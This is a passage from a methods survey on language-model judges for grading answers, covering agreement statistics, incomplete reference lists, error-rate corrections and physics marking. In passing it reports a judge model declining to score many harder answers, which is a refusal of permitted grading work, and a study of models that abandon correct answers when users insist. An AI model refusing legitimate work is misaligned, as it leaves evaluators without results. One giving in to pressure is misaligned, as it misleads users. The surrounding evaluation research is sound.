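Every judge described so far dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models are much stronger, so GPT-3.5's failures on Bing Chat's answers are now of historical interest. It is less certain how much better the newer judges are, partly because some evaluators now check judges against one another instead of against people.

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) report the largest figures of this kind in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*. To study how well language models use retrieved documents, they had to mark a very large number of short answers to questions from Natural Questions and two similar collections, HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They accept any answer that contains a reference answer. Three small commercial models, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, judge the rest by majority vote. In EVOUNA, human raters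 judged 96% or more of the answers that string matching accepted to be correct, which supports accepting such answers automatically, at least for questions like these.

Across 610,500 answers, the three judges had a Fleiss' kappa (an agreement coefficient for more than two raters) of 0.83. Pairs of judges agreed on 91.8% of answers on average. GPT-5-mini and Gemini agreed most often, on 94.6%, and Claude Haiku disagreed with each of them on nearly 10%.

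The sample is less informative than its size suggests because it comes from only 1,500 questions, which eleven models answered under 37 retrieval conditions. If a judge misreads one reference answer, the mistake can recur hundreds of times. The more basic limitation is that judges can agree and still be wrong, for instance when all three accept the same loose paraphrase.

The disagreements do, however, set a lower bound on the judges' average error rate. When the three verdicts on an answer are not unanimous, at least one judge must be wrong. The pairwise figures imply that this happened on about 12% of the answers, so the three judges' error rates average at least 4%. Their true error rates could be higher, because disagreements don't reveal errors that all three judges make on the same answer. The majority vote may be more accurate than the individual judges, but agreement among them cannot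 show by how much.

The 0.88 reported by Thakur and colleagues measures agreement with a person on 3,600 answers, but newer models have long since replaced the judges they tested. Cao and colleagues tested newer judges, but their 0.83 does not directly measure agreement with people. The lower figure is therefore not evidence of a decline, and neither figure shows how well current judges agree with people.

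Two 2026 papers on related tasks use human checks for different purposes. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory of AI agents with 2,496 open-ended questions about logs of the agents' past actions. The paper validates its judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, against both people and four other models. In *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026), two annotators examined 577 question-answer pairs about long videos and found that 96.9% of the questions could be answered from the assigned clip. This checks the questions but does not show how accurately the judge later grades the answers.

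## Questions with several correct answers and incomplete references

A judge can usually treat the reference list as complete for trivia questions. For many other questions, the list omits answers that a competent person would accept, and a judge that follows it will reject them.

### Five ways to have more than one answer

In the mildest case, a correct answer differs from the reference only in wording. "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan" refer to the same man, and a judge can match them without knowing anything about basketball.

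Correct answers can also differ in precision. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, point out that both "August 4, 1961" and "1961" correctly answer the question of when Barack Obama was born. If someone asks where the Guildhall School of Music and Drama is and the reference list contains only "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", "London" is marked wrong even though it is true. Answers must still meet some minimum level of precision, because otherwise "Earth" would be an acceptable answer to any question about where a person was born.

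*QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) collects questions that ask for a long list, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted. Every question has at least five answers, and the average is 13. A response with only four correct names is therefore partly right, and a correct name missing from the reference list looks like a mistake. The researchers took most of the lists from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and kept an answer only if a program found a Wikipedia sentence that supported it. They kept a question if at least 80% of its answers passed this check, so its list can lack up to a fifth of the answers in the database, as well as any correct answers missing from the database.

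Ambiguous questions have a different answer for each reading. "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, had workers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. More than half of the questions in the development and test portions had several answers. Even careful workers missed some. When two of them worked on the same question, their answer lists matched with an F1 of only 61 out of 100. Only 47% of the training questions, which had one worker each, were marked as ambiguous, and the researchers presume that the lone workers overlooked answers. The number of acceptable answers recorded for a question therefore depends partly on how thoroughly workers searched.

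Finally, a question with one clear meaning can have independent alternative answers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, give the example "How should I organize my desk?" Their test classes a question as ambiguous if some of its valid answers cannot be true together under one interpretation. Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict as the capital of Georgia, while Rome, Italy and Europe can all be correct as the location of the Colosseum. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not ambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine stands, and its answers name the peak, the state and the country.

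A dataset's makers can reword an ambiguous question until only one answer remains, and they can complete a list of drafted players, but they can never complete a list of desk tips.

### Marking by the facts

Reference coverage is the share of correct candidate answers that match some stored reference in meaning. To measure it, someone has to mark answers without looking at the references. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) did this in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, using answers from EVOUNA, the validation set described in the previous section. EVOUNA's own annotators had marked the answers against the references.

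The team drew 998 answers to 998 different questions, half marked correct in EVOUNA and half marked incorrect. Two annotators independently labelled 400 of these. They saw only the question and the answer, looked up the facts themselves, and recorded a source for each label. An answer counted as correct if it answered the question without a material factual error. The 400 consisted of all 167 answers on which the team's new grader, FactForm, disagreed with at least one of three ordinary language-model judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the rest. The team then weighted the results to make them representative of all 998 answers.

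Without references, the annotators agreed less than EVOUNA's annotators did. Cohen's kappa was 0.74 overall, 0.85 on the random answers and 0.50 on the disputed ones. A third person settled the 44 disagreements, after which 384 answers had a clear verdict.

About 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were factually correct, while about 4% of those marked correct were wrong. For example, "Columbus" was marked incorrect because one reference list still gives Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio. If EVOUNA's verdicts are treated as a proxy for matching the references, the references covered about 78% of the factually correct answers in this sample. However, the sample contains unusually many rejected answers. People marked about 73% of the answers from EVOUNA's five systems on Natural Questions correct, and with that mix, the same error rates imply coverage of roughly 90%.

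The three ordinary judges, all running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were given only the references. The one that gave yes-or-no verdicts rejected 20% of the factually correct answers and accepted 3% of the wrong ones. The other two could give partial credit, and they marked correct answers 16 to 17 points below full marks on average. Oversampling answers that EVOUNA rejects exaggerates these errors, but the errors in earlier data were also mostly too strict. Among 624 answers that the team used to develop FactForm, yes-or-no judging against the references was too strict 66 times and too lenient five times.

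### How FactForm marks an answer

FactForm relies on the references when an answer matches one and checks outside facts when it doesn't. First, a language model uses the question to write up to three Wikipedia search queries. A program collects about 4,000 characters from the results, and the model condenses them into a short note or reports that the text does not settle the question. The search does not use the answer under review, so the answer cannot influence the evidence.

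The judge then receives the question, the references, the note and the answer, and fills in a form with fixed options. A program converts its choices into a score:

| What the judge selects | Score |
|---|---|
| No substantive answer | 0 |
| Several candidate answers, with no choice among them | 0.25 |
| Matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
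| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Coarser than the references, note silent | 0.85 |
| Only some of the items requested, note silent | 0.6 |
| A different answer, note silent: correct, unsure or incorrect by the judge's own knowledge | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 |

If the answer also states something false about the specific thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. The judge separately estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and this estimate makes up a tenth of the final score.

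"Columbus" differs from the reference "Cleveland", but the note supports it, so it gets full marks. The note also supports "Melbourne" as the place Dame Edna Everage comes from, though it is less specific than the reference, Moonee Ponds. The procedure went wrong on a question about which Beaufort scale number equates to a gale. The reference was 8, but FactForm accepted the answer 9 because the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9.

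On the 384 answers, FactForm marked correct answers an average of 8 points too low, compared with 20 for the yes-or-no judge. But it gave wrong answers an average of 7 points out of 100 instead of 3. The average of the two errors fell from 11.2 to 7.7 points. All of the improvement came from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, and the yes-or-no judge did better on those EVOUNA marks correct. The average error does not depend on how many answers are correct, but it does depend on the share of correct answers that the references miss. The sampling raised that share, so FactForm's advantage would be smaller on an ordinary mix of answers.

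### Choosing a confidence measure with faulty marks

Feng and colleagues began with a different problem. A model can output a probability that its answer is right, and a developer can let it answer only when that probability exceeds a threshold. These probabilities are often badly off, so developers adjust them with a curve fitted to marked answers. They then keep whichever version, raw or adjusted, has the lower Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the mark (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

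The team asked two models 300 questions and used exact match to fit the confidence adjustments and choose among them. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen versions did 0.239 better than raw confidence when graded by exact match, but 0.103 worse when graded by humans. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 answers that humans judged correct and accepted none of the 26 they judged wrong.

One of these answers shows how this happens. The answer is correct, its raw confidence is 1.00 and its adjusted confidence is 0.72. With the right mark, the squared gaps are 0 for raw confidence and 0.078 for adjusted confidence, so raw is better. Exact match gives the answer a 0, which changes the gaps to 1 and 0.518 and makes the adjusted version look better. In general, a marking error shifts the difference between the two squared gaps (adjusted minus raw) by

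shift = −2 × (adjusted − raw) × (mark − truth)

Here that is −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56, which moves the difference from +0.078 to −0.482. When exact match rejects a correct answer, it favours the version that was less confident in that answer, so the errors add up if one version is consistently less confident. With a threshold of 0.8, the versions that exact match favoured would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 than raw confidence, while stopping only 8 more wrong ones.

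This reversal mainly reflects a problem with exact match. Every language-model judge tested led to the same choice as the human labels on the pooled answers. In a repeat with 255 new questions, the versions chosen using exact match scored only 0.017 worse than raw confidence under human labels, and the confidence interval included zero. There is also little evidence that FactForm leads to better choices. On the 998 EVOUNA answers, it led to the same choice as most of the other graders and narrowly missed the version that scored best under human labels.

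### Multiple-choice questions without the choices

Incomplete references also arise when researchers turn multiple-choice questions into free-form ones. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this conversion in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* because the options can reveal the answer. They trained a small model on the options alone, and it picked the right one 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions with ten options each. Their alternative, answer matching, gives the model only the question. A judge then compares the free-form response with the correct option, which serves as the reference answer.

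Removing the options from a multiple-choice question, however, can leave it with several correct answers or make it unanswerable. One biology question in MMLU-Pro asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The correct option lists the nuclear membrane, histones, mitochondria and three other items. A student who sees the options can tell which list the examiner wants. Without them, "a nucleus, lysosomes and peroxisomes" is a good answer that does not match the reference. Other questions, such as those that ask which of the following statements is true, cannot be answered without the options.

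The researchers therefore filtered the questions. For MMLU-Pro, a language model rated how well each of the 12,000 questions worked without its answer options, and about 5,500 passed. The researchers drew 800 of these, balanced across subjects. Two of them then rated whether each question was specific enough and had only one correct answer, apart from paraphrases. They kept the 493 questions that both raters thought met both criteria. The pass rates suggest that fewer than a third of MMLU-Pro's questions would pass both stages. Of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, 126 remained after filtering. The filter also changed the mix of subjects, leaving far fewer questions in law, psychology and history.

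On the remaining questions, recent models agreed with a human marker about as well as the two human markers agreed with each other. The markers, who lacked expertise in most of the subjects, had also compared each response with the reference. The result therefore shows that current models can recognise a reworded reference answer when it is the only correct answer. The filter had removed the questions on which a model might reject a correct answer because the reference gave a different one. Chandak and colleagues say that their results do not apply to questions with several correct answers.

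They are less careful about rankings, and suggest that unfiltered questions may be good enough for comparing models because questions without a unique answer only add noise. But when they moved from multiple choice to answer matching, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B dropped considerably in the rankings on the unfiltered MMLU-Pro questions and not on the filtered ones. Noise that affected all models equally would not lower these two in particular. Perhaps they more often gave correct answers that differed from the reference, but the paper does not test this.

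### Carrying error rates over to other questions

Suppose that on single-answer questions, a judge accepts 98% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of wrong ones (its specificity). On questions with incomplete references, it still rejects 95% of wrong answers but accepts only 60% of correct ones. In both cases, the model under test gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct.

| | Single-answer questions | Incomplete references |
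|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 700 | 686 | 420 |
| Wrong answers rejected, of 300 | 285 | 285 |
| Agreement with the truth | 97% | 71% |
| Measured score | 70% | 43.5% |
| Score corrected with the single-answer error rates | 70% | 41% |
| Score corrected with the right error rates | 70% | 70% |

The correction in the last two rows comes from the earlier formula for the share of answers that a judge reports as correct, here called "observed". Collecting the terms with *x*, the true share, gives

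observed = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × x + 1 − specificity

and therefore

x = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the single-answer rates, the estimate is (0.435 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.385 / 0.93, or 41%. With the correct sensitivity of 0.60, the denominator is 0.55 and the estimate is 70%.

The correction made the score worse because, at the single-answer rates, the judge slightly inflates any true score below about 71%. The formula therefore subtracted a little when it should have added 26.5 points. If the judge treats correct answers missing from the list exactly like wrong ones, 41% is the share of answers that match a reference, rather than the share that are correct, which the developer wanted to know. Coverage in this example would be 41/70, or about 59%.

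Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of answers that people have also marked, and derive a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both the test set and the calibration set. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the interval contained the true score about 95% of the time.

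Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show that the corrected score stays unbiased when the calibration set and the test set differ in their share of correct answers. This is an advantage over several rival methods, which need the two shares to be equal. But the proof assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and they justify this by noting that evaluators usually keep the same judge and the same prompt. In the example above, sensitivity drops because the references are less complete, even though the judge and the prompt are unchanged.

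*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The study used these rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. This correction assumes that the error rates are constant, which the paper lists as a limitation.

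Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, one judge's Youden's J, the denominator in the correction, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the worse of the two subjects studied in detail, a shared correction ranked the weaker model first, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. The bias from mismatched rates is proportional to 1/J, so it is larger when the judge is poor. Fiedler recommends checking J separately for each model before using a shared correction.

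Incomplete references can make a judge's error rate differ between models. Suppose one model gives conventional answers and another gives less usual ones. The judge accepts 88% of the first model's correct answers and 60% of the second's, along with 5% of the incorrect answers from each. If 65% of the first model's answers and 70% of the second's are correct, the judge's scores will be 59% and 43.5%.

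The safest course is to measure the error rates again on the new questions, with raters who can overrule the references. If the raters mark against the list instead, the judge's sensitivity will again look close to 0.98, and the correction will again give 41%. Even with good labels, the result will be less precise, because when J is 0.55, a one-point error in the observed score becomes a 1.8-point error in the corrected score.

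### Longer reference lists

The obvious remedy is to add the missing answers. Yona and colleagues automated this for answers less specific than the reference. They gave a language model each question, its answer and short descriptions from Wikidata, and asked it to list answers from most specific to most general. The lists averaged 2.9 answers across 12,452 questions. In a manual check of 358 answers, all were true, though some were trivial or out of order. A response counts as correct if it matches any answer on the list, and a separate score gives more credit for more specific matches.

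The longer lists made little difference when models answered in their usual way, because the models tended to give specific answers even when those were wrong. When the researchers had models answer with only what several of their own attempts had in common, such as a year instead of a full date, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average. How well a reference list works can therefore depend on how the models answer.

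Answers from the models under test can help reveal gaps in the reference list. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) built *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* to test models on the Kiswahili and English taught in the first years of school. During development, they noticed that many models gave the same valid synonym, which was missing from the reference list. A native speaker of Kiswahili later edited ten questions, mostly to add valid answers. Looking for common unlisted answers takes little work and seems worth copying, but someone still has to check them, since models also share mistakes. The method will also miss a correct answer that only one model gives.

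Complete references matter especially in this benchmark because its judges must reject any synonym the reference doesn't list. The prompt lets them overlook only differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing. Three judges from different companies agreed on 97.5% to 98.7% of the Kiswahili short answers, depending on the pair. Since all three were given the same rule about synonyms, their agreement does not show how many correct answers they rejected.

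### Outside facts

FactForm's results suggest that looking up facts helps, but less than the headline comparison implies. The best ordinary judge had an average error of 11.2 points. FactForm's judge had an average error of 8.7 points without the Wikipedia note, when it had only its own knowledge for answers that did not match a reference, and 7.7 with the note. Much of the improvement therefore came from the form and from letting the judge overrule the references. The ordinary judges could not overrule them because their instructions confined them to the evidence supplied. Adding the same note to that evidence reduced their errors to between 9.5 and 9.7 points.

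The result also depends on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's error was 7.1 points and the ordinary judges' was about 5, on the 285 answers that all the graders scored. This doesn't prove that FactForm is worse, because the difference was within the margin of error and Terra had declined to score many of the harder answers under the ordinary prompts. But only the DeepSeek results show an advantage for FactForm.

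Retrieval also has gaps, as the Wikipedia text did not settle 212 of the 998 questions. FactForm also cost about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge. Feng and colleagues accept that matching answers against references is hard to improve on when the references are complete and up to date.

### Judging without references

A judge that grades without references avoids errors caused by incomplete ones, but it has to work out the correct answer itself. Chandak and colleagues tested this on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. DeepSeek V3 had a Scott's pi of 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. In more than 80% of the errors they made without references on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini accepted a wrong answer.

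These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have more knowledge. The comparison also used questions with a single correct answer, for which the references were complete. When references are incomplete, a judge that uses them rejects too many correct answers, while a judge without them accepts too many wrong ones, which may do less harm. In the example above, a judge without references that had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.65 would report 77%, much closer to the true 70% than the other judge's 43.5%. But its J would be 0.60, hardly better than the other judge's 0.55, so it would be nearly as poor at showing differences between models.

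Some questions with many correct answers are easy to mark without a reference. If the task is to draw a network in which the shortest route between two points has five steps, a program can count the steps. Comparing answers with one stored network would mark almost every correct answer wrong. Advice on organising a desk has no such test, so researchers need written criteria or people's preferences to mark it.

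## Physics exams marked by the same judges in different formats

The studies described so far used different judges on different questions, which makes it hard to tell how much the kind of question matters. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had the same language models mark four kinds of physics work and compared their marks with those from people at Durham University.

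The judges were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The team also averaged their marks into a "committee" mark. Two of the four sets had questions with fairly definite answers. One contained 771 questions from Durham's own exams, mostly worth three to six marks, and the people who had set the questions marked the answers. The other contained 1,151 questions, mostly worth one or two marks, from textbooks and from GCSE and A-level papers, which English pupils sit at about 16 and 18. Three people marked each of these answers using the reference answer, and their majority vote became the label. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers for an earlier study. Only 57% of the school and textbook answers earned full marks, so there were enough mistakes to test the judges properly.

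The third set contained 55 scripts, each made up of five short essays on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five people marked every script. The fourth set contained 1,400 plots from a coding course, which three people marked from 0 to 5. People produced some of the essays and plots, and language models produced the rest.

The judges marked the school and textbook answers under three conditions. In the blind condition they saw only the question and the answer. In the second they also received the correct solution. In the third they received a false solution, which DeepSeek made from the correct one by, for example, flipping a sign or doubling the main number. Durham does not release its exam solutions, so the judges marked the Durham answers only in the blind condition.

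### Agreement by format

The table gives the committee's average error as a share of the available marks, and the Spearman rank correlation between its marks and the human marks. The correlation is 1 when the judge and the humans rank the answers in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. For the plots, the table shows the range across GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini, because the other two judges could not read images.

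| Work marked | What the judges received besides the work | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| University exam answers | Question | 21.6% | 0.70 |
| School and textbook answers | Question | 12.7% | 0.85 |
| School and textbook answers | Question and correct solution | 8.3% | 0.89 |
| School and textbook answers | Question and false solution | 31.6% | 0.77 |
| Essays | Question | 13.4% | 0.09 |
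| Essays | Question and marking guidance | 12.9% | −0.04 |
| Essays | Question, guidance and five marked examples | 3.2% | 0.03 |
| Plots | Task, student's notebook and 0–5 scale | 6–10% | 0.84–0.91 |

On the school and textbook questions, the human markers' average error was 5.1%, lower than any judge's. But each marker's own vote counted towards the majority, which makes the human error look smaller than it is, as in the trivia experiment. A marker whose vote was left out of the majority would probably have an error between 5% and 10%. When given the solution, Claude had an error of 6.5% and Gemini 7.0%, so these two judges may be about as accurate as one more human marker on this material. Yeadon and colleagues treat their results on these questions as an upper bound, since GPT-3.5's answers may be easier for models to mark than a student's.

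The lower correlation on the university exams is harder to interpret. Only one person marked each answer, so nobody knows how closely two question setters would have agreed.

### Essays that people could not rank either

A correlation of 0.09 looks like a plain failure by the judges. But the five human markers barely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.054 between pairs. If *k* markers correlate with one another at *r* on average, another marker of the same quality should correlate with their mean mark at about

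expected correlation = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.054 and *k* = 5, this gives an expected correlation of 0.11 for a sixth human marker. The five judges' blind correlations ranged from −0.01 to 0.15, so they did about as well. With only 55 scripts, each of these figures is uncertain by about ±0.25. The essay results therefore cannot show that the judges are worse than people at marking essays, and Yeadon and colleagues do not claim that they are.

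Across repeated runs, DeepSeek ranked the essays in much the same order (the correlation between runs was above 0.8), but that order was almost unrelated to the human ranking. The model was evidently applying a stable standard, but not necessarily a good one.

The last essay condition shows that a low average error can be misleading. After the judges saw five sample scripts with their human marks, the committee's error fell from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, well below the 6.8 by which two human markers typically differed, but the rank correlation stayed near zero. The judges had learned roughly where marks tend to fall. The scripts' average human marks, scaled to 100, ran from 61 at the 5th percentile to 71 at the 95th, so a program that gave every script 67 without reading it would probably have been off by only about 2.5 marks.

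### Nine good answers and five zeros each

Yeadon and colleagues then looked for school and textbook answers on which all five judges completely reversed the human verdict. In the blind condition, nine answers that had earned full marks from people got zero from every judge.

Some of the nine were estimates. One question asks roughly how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor, given shelves eight high, corridors 1.5 metres wide and books 4 centimetres thick. The reference answer is 600,000. As the paper paraphrases it, the question doesn't say how deep the bookcases are or whether they hold books on both sides. Double-sided bookcases half a metre deep give 700,000, while single-sided ones a quarter of a metre deep give 400,000. A physics teacher would accept any answer based on sensible assumptions, and the human markers accepted GPT-3.5's, but all five judges rejected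 it.

Other cases involved rounding. A football pitch 100 metres long is 9.361 yards longer than one of 100 yards, and the textbook rounds this to 9.4. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 and got five zeros. Yeadon and colleagues attribute the zeros to judges rigidly requiring an exact match, but a blind judge is given no figure to match and can only compare the answer with its own calculation, so the cause is unclear. The remaining cases were sound explanations of a physical process that were organised differently from what the judges apparently expected.

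The judges also made the opposite mistake. In the blind condition, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that people had marked zero. Yeadon and colleagues describe these as plausible-looking numbers that the judges failed to check. In the two examples they print, the arithmetic is roughly right and the disputed step is an assumption. One question asks for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 gave the force of the water alone, while the textbook includes the air pressing down on it. The other asks how much water a man must evaporate to lose a given amount of energy. The textbook's answer of 2.59 kilograms fits evaporation at body temperature, while GPT-3.5's 2.76 kilograms fits evaporation near boiling point.

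### Where the solution helped

Supplying the correct solution cut the number of wrong answers that every judge accepted from 13 to 2, because the number in the solution shows which assumption the examiner wanted. The number of correct answers that every judge rejected rose from 9 to 12. The solution to the library question is a single number with no acceptable range, so a judge that treats it as the only acceptable value will reject good estimates with more confidence than before. This is another problem of reference coverage, but here no list could include every reasonable estimate.

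Across the whole set, too, nearly all the benefit of the solution came from catching wrong or incomplete answers. On the 652 answers that people gave full marks, the committee's average error was 7.9% blind and 8.4% with the solution, so the solution did not help. On the other 499, the published averages imply that the error fell from about 19% blind to about 8% with the solution.

The rise from nine to 12 is weak evidence on its own, since a difference of three answers could be chance. The prompt with the solution also told judges to "be strict about what earns credit", which the blind prompt did not, and strictness alone could produce a few more zeros. The same prompt told judges to credit correct alternative methods, apparently without much effect on these items. A better test would have kept the strictness instruction the same in both prompts.

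Even when given the solution, the judges did not apply a consistent numerical tolerance. All five gave full marks to an answer of about 5,882 newtons, 2% above the solution's 5,760, although the human markers had given it zero. Yet the rejected figure of 9.361 yards differs from its reference by less than 0.5%.

When given the false solution, all five judges gave a mark of zero to five longer answers that people had marked fully correct. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges rely on a reference solution instead of checking the physics. The judges did so in these runs, but they were partly following the prompt, which told them to mark by comparison with the solution. Asking DeepSeek to reason step by step lowered its error with a false solution from 37% to 25%, still well above its 18.5% with no solution.

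### When every judge agrees

Developers often use several judges and treat unanimity as a sign that the verdict is right. In the physics study, this assumption was usually reasonable. Total reversals by all five judges affected 22 of the 1,151 answers in the blind condition and 14 with the solution. The more the five marks on a school or textbook answer varied, the larger the committee's error tended to be (rank correlation 0.85). If people re-marked the 20% of answers with the widest spread, they would cover 59% of the committee's total error. But this procedure cannot find answers that all five judges marked zero, because those marks have no spread. It also works only where there is a single target. The same correlation was 0.40 on the university exams, 0.13 on the plots and −0.28 on the essays.

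Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel's shared mistakes cost it. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and a judge was wrong if it differed from their majority. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of *k* judges is worth

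effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For these nine judges φ was 0.391, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.2. As the panel grows, the value approaches 1/φ, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of pairs and its best member on 71.8%. On a second collection of such pairs, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points, though finding the best member takes human labels.

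All nine judges gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. Kohli calculates that independent judges of this accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

However, some of these errors are minority opinions. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, so many majority labels represent a narrow preference. Ambiguity is not the full explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on those 179 easier pairs. Kohli also reports that human panels are about twice as independent, worth four to six votes, but these panels were simulated by drawing labels at random from the 100 collected for each pair. Random drawing removes the effect of habits that particular people share across pairs, so it probably makes people look more independent than they are.

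*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. The study tested whether models abandon an answer when a user insists on a different one. Two judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled more than 100,000 replies, and three people then labelled a sample without seeing the judges' verdicts. Where the two judges agreed, the human majority agreed with them in 118 of 120 cases. The sample contained similar numbers of replies that gave in and replies that did not, so an imbalance between the two cannot explain the high agreement.

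Two judges who agreed were right more often than nine who agreed, probably because the two did not have to work out the answer themselves. Yang and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, where one existed, and the answer the user was pushing. They told the judges only to identify the reply's final answer, not to solve the question. A gap in knowledge that both models share can do little harm in this task, because the prompt contains everything needed for the verdict. Kohli's judges had to work out the relation between the sentences, and the blind physics judges had to do the physics. Giving judges the physics solutions only partly removed this difference, since they still had to decide how close an answer had to be to the solution.

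The reading task was also fairly clear to the three human annotators, who had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 across the whole sample. The 60 replies where the two judges disagreed about whether the model had given in were themselves unclear. On those replies, the annotators' kappa dropped to 0.46, and their majority sided with Claude 29 times and GPT 27 times.

The comparison is confounded because Yang and colleagues used newer judges at their highest reasoning setting, while Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o mini. Reasoning alone may not solve the problem, since asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. The 118 matches justify relying on the two judges' consensus for the other replies in that study, but not for a task where the judges must supply the answer themselves.

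### One judge on a closed and an open task

If a judge agrees with people less on an open task than on a closed one, the judge may be worse at the open task, or people may agree less with each other on it. Three other studies used the same judges on both kinds of task and also measured agreement between people.

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) tested whether a diary chatbot remembers earlier conversations. Their judge, GPT-5.4-nano, made closed decisions about whether a reply showed knowledge of a particular fact, and open decisions about whether a reply showed memory of the topic the user had mentioned.

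In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 score what people produced with a chatbot's help. Participants recreated a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job and invented funny phrases to fit given initials. Three people rated 54 submissions from each task on the same criteria.

*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) is the oldest comparison. It used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1 70B as judges, all since superseded. The judges marked answers to 100 questions from TriviaQA and 100 from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The last two rows of the table show averages of the published kappas.

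| Study and task | Measure | Between people | Judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumida and colleagues: particular fact | Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.62 and 0.65 |
| Sumida and colleagues: memory of topic | Cohen's kappa | 0.57 | 0.43 and 0.21 |
| Morabito and colleagues: image | Rank correlation | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Morabito and colleagues: job message | Rank correlation | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Morabito and colleagues: funny phrases | Rank correlation | 0.23 | 0.16 |
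| Badshah and Sajjad: TriviaQA | Kappa | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Badshah and Sajjad: TruthfulQA | Kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Human agreement fell on the open task in every study, so the task explains at least part of each drop. In the first two studies, the judge's agreement fell more than human agreement did.

In the MemUse data, the judge came close to human agreement on particular facts but fell well short of it on memory of a topic. Its overall rate hid this shortfall, because it found memory in 51.8% of the 56 replies, the same share as the second annotator. Their kappa of 0.21 means that they gave the same verdict on only about 34 replies. A second judge would not have revealed the problem either, because when Sumida and colleagues repeated the labelling with the stronger GPT-5.5, it agreed with the original judge, GPT-5.4-nano, on 94.6% of the replies.

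In a first round, two annotators working without examples had a kappa of only 0.19 on the open question, because one found memory in 72% of replies and the other in 23%. The researchers then recruited two new annotators and took them through three worked examples, after which kappa was 0.57. The judge never received those examples, so its low agreement may partly reflect a convention it was not shown. All of these figures also have wide margins of error because the sample was small.

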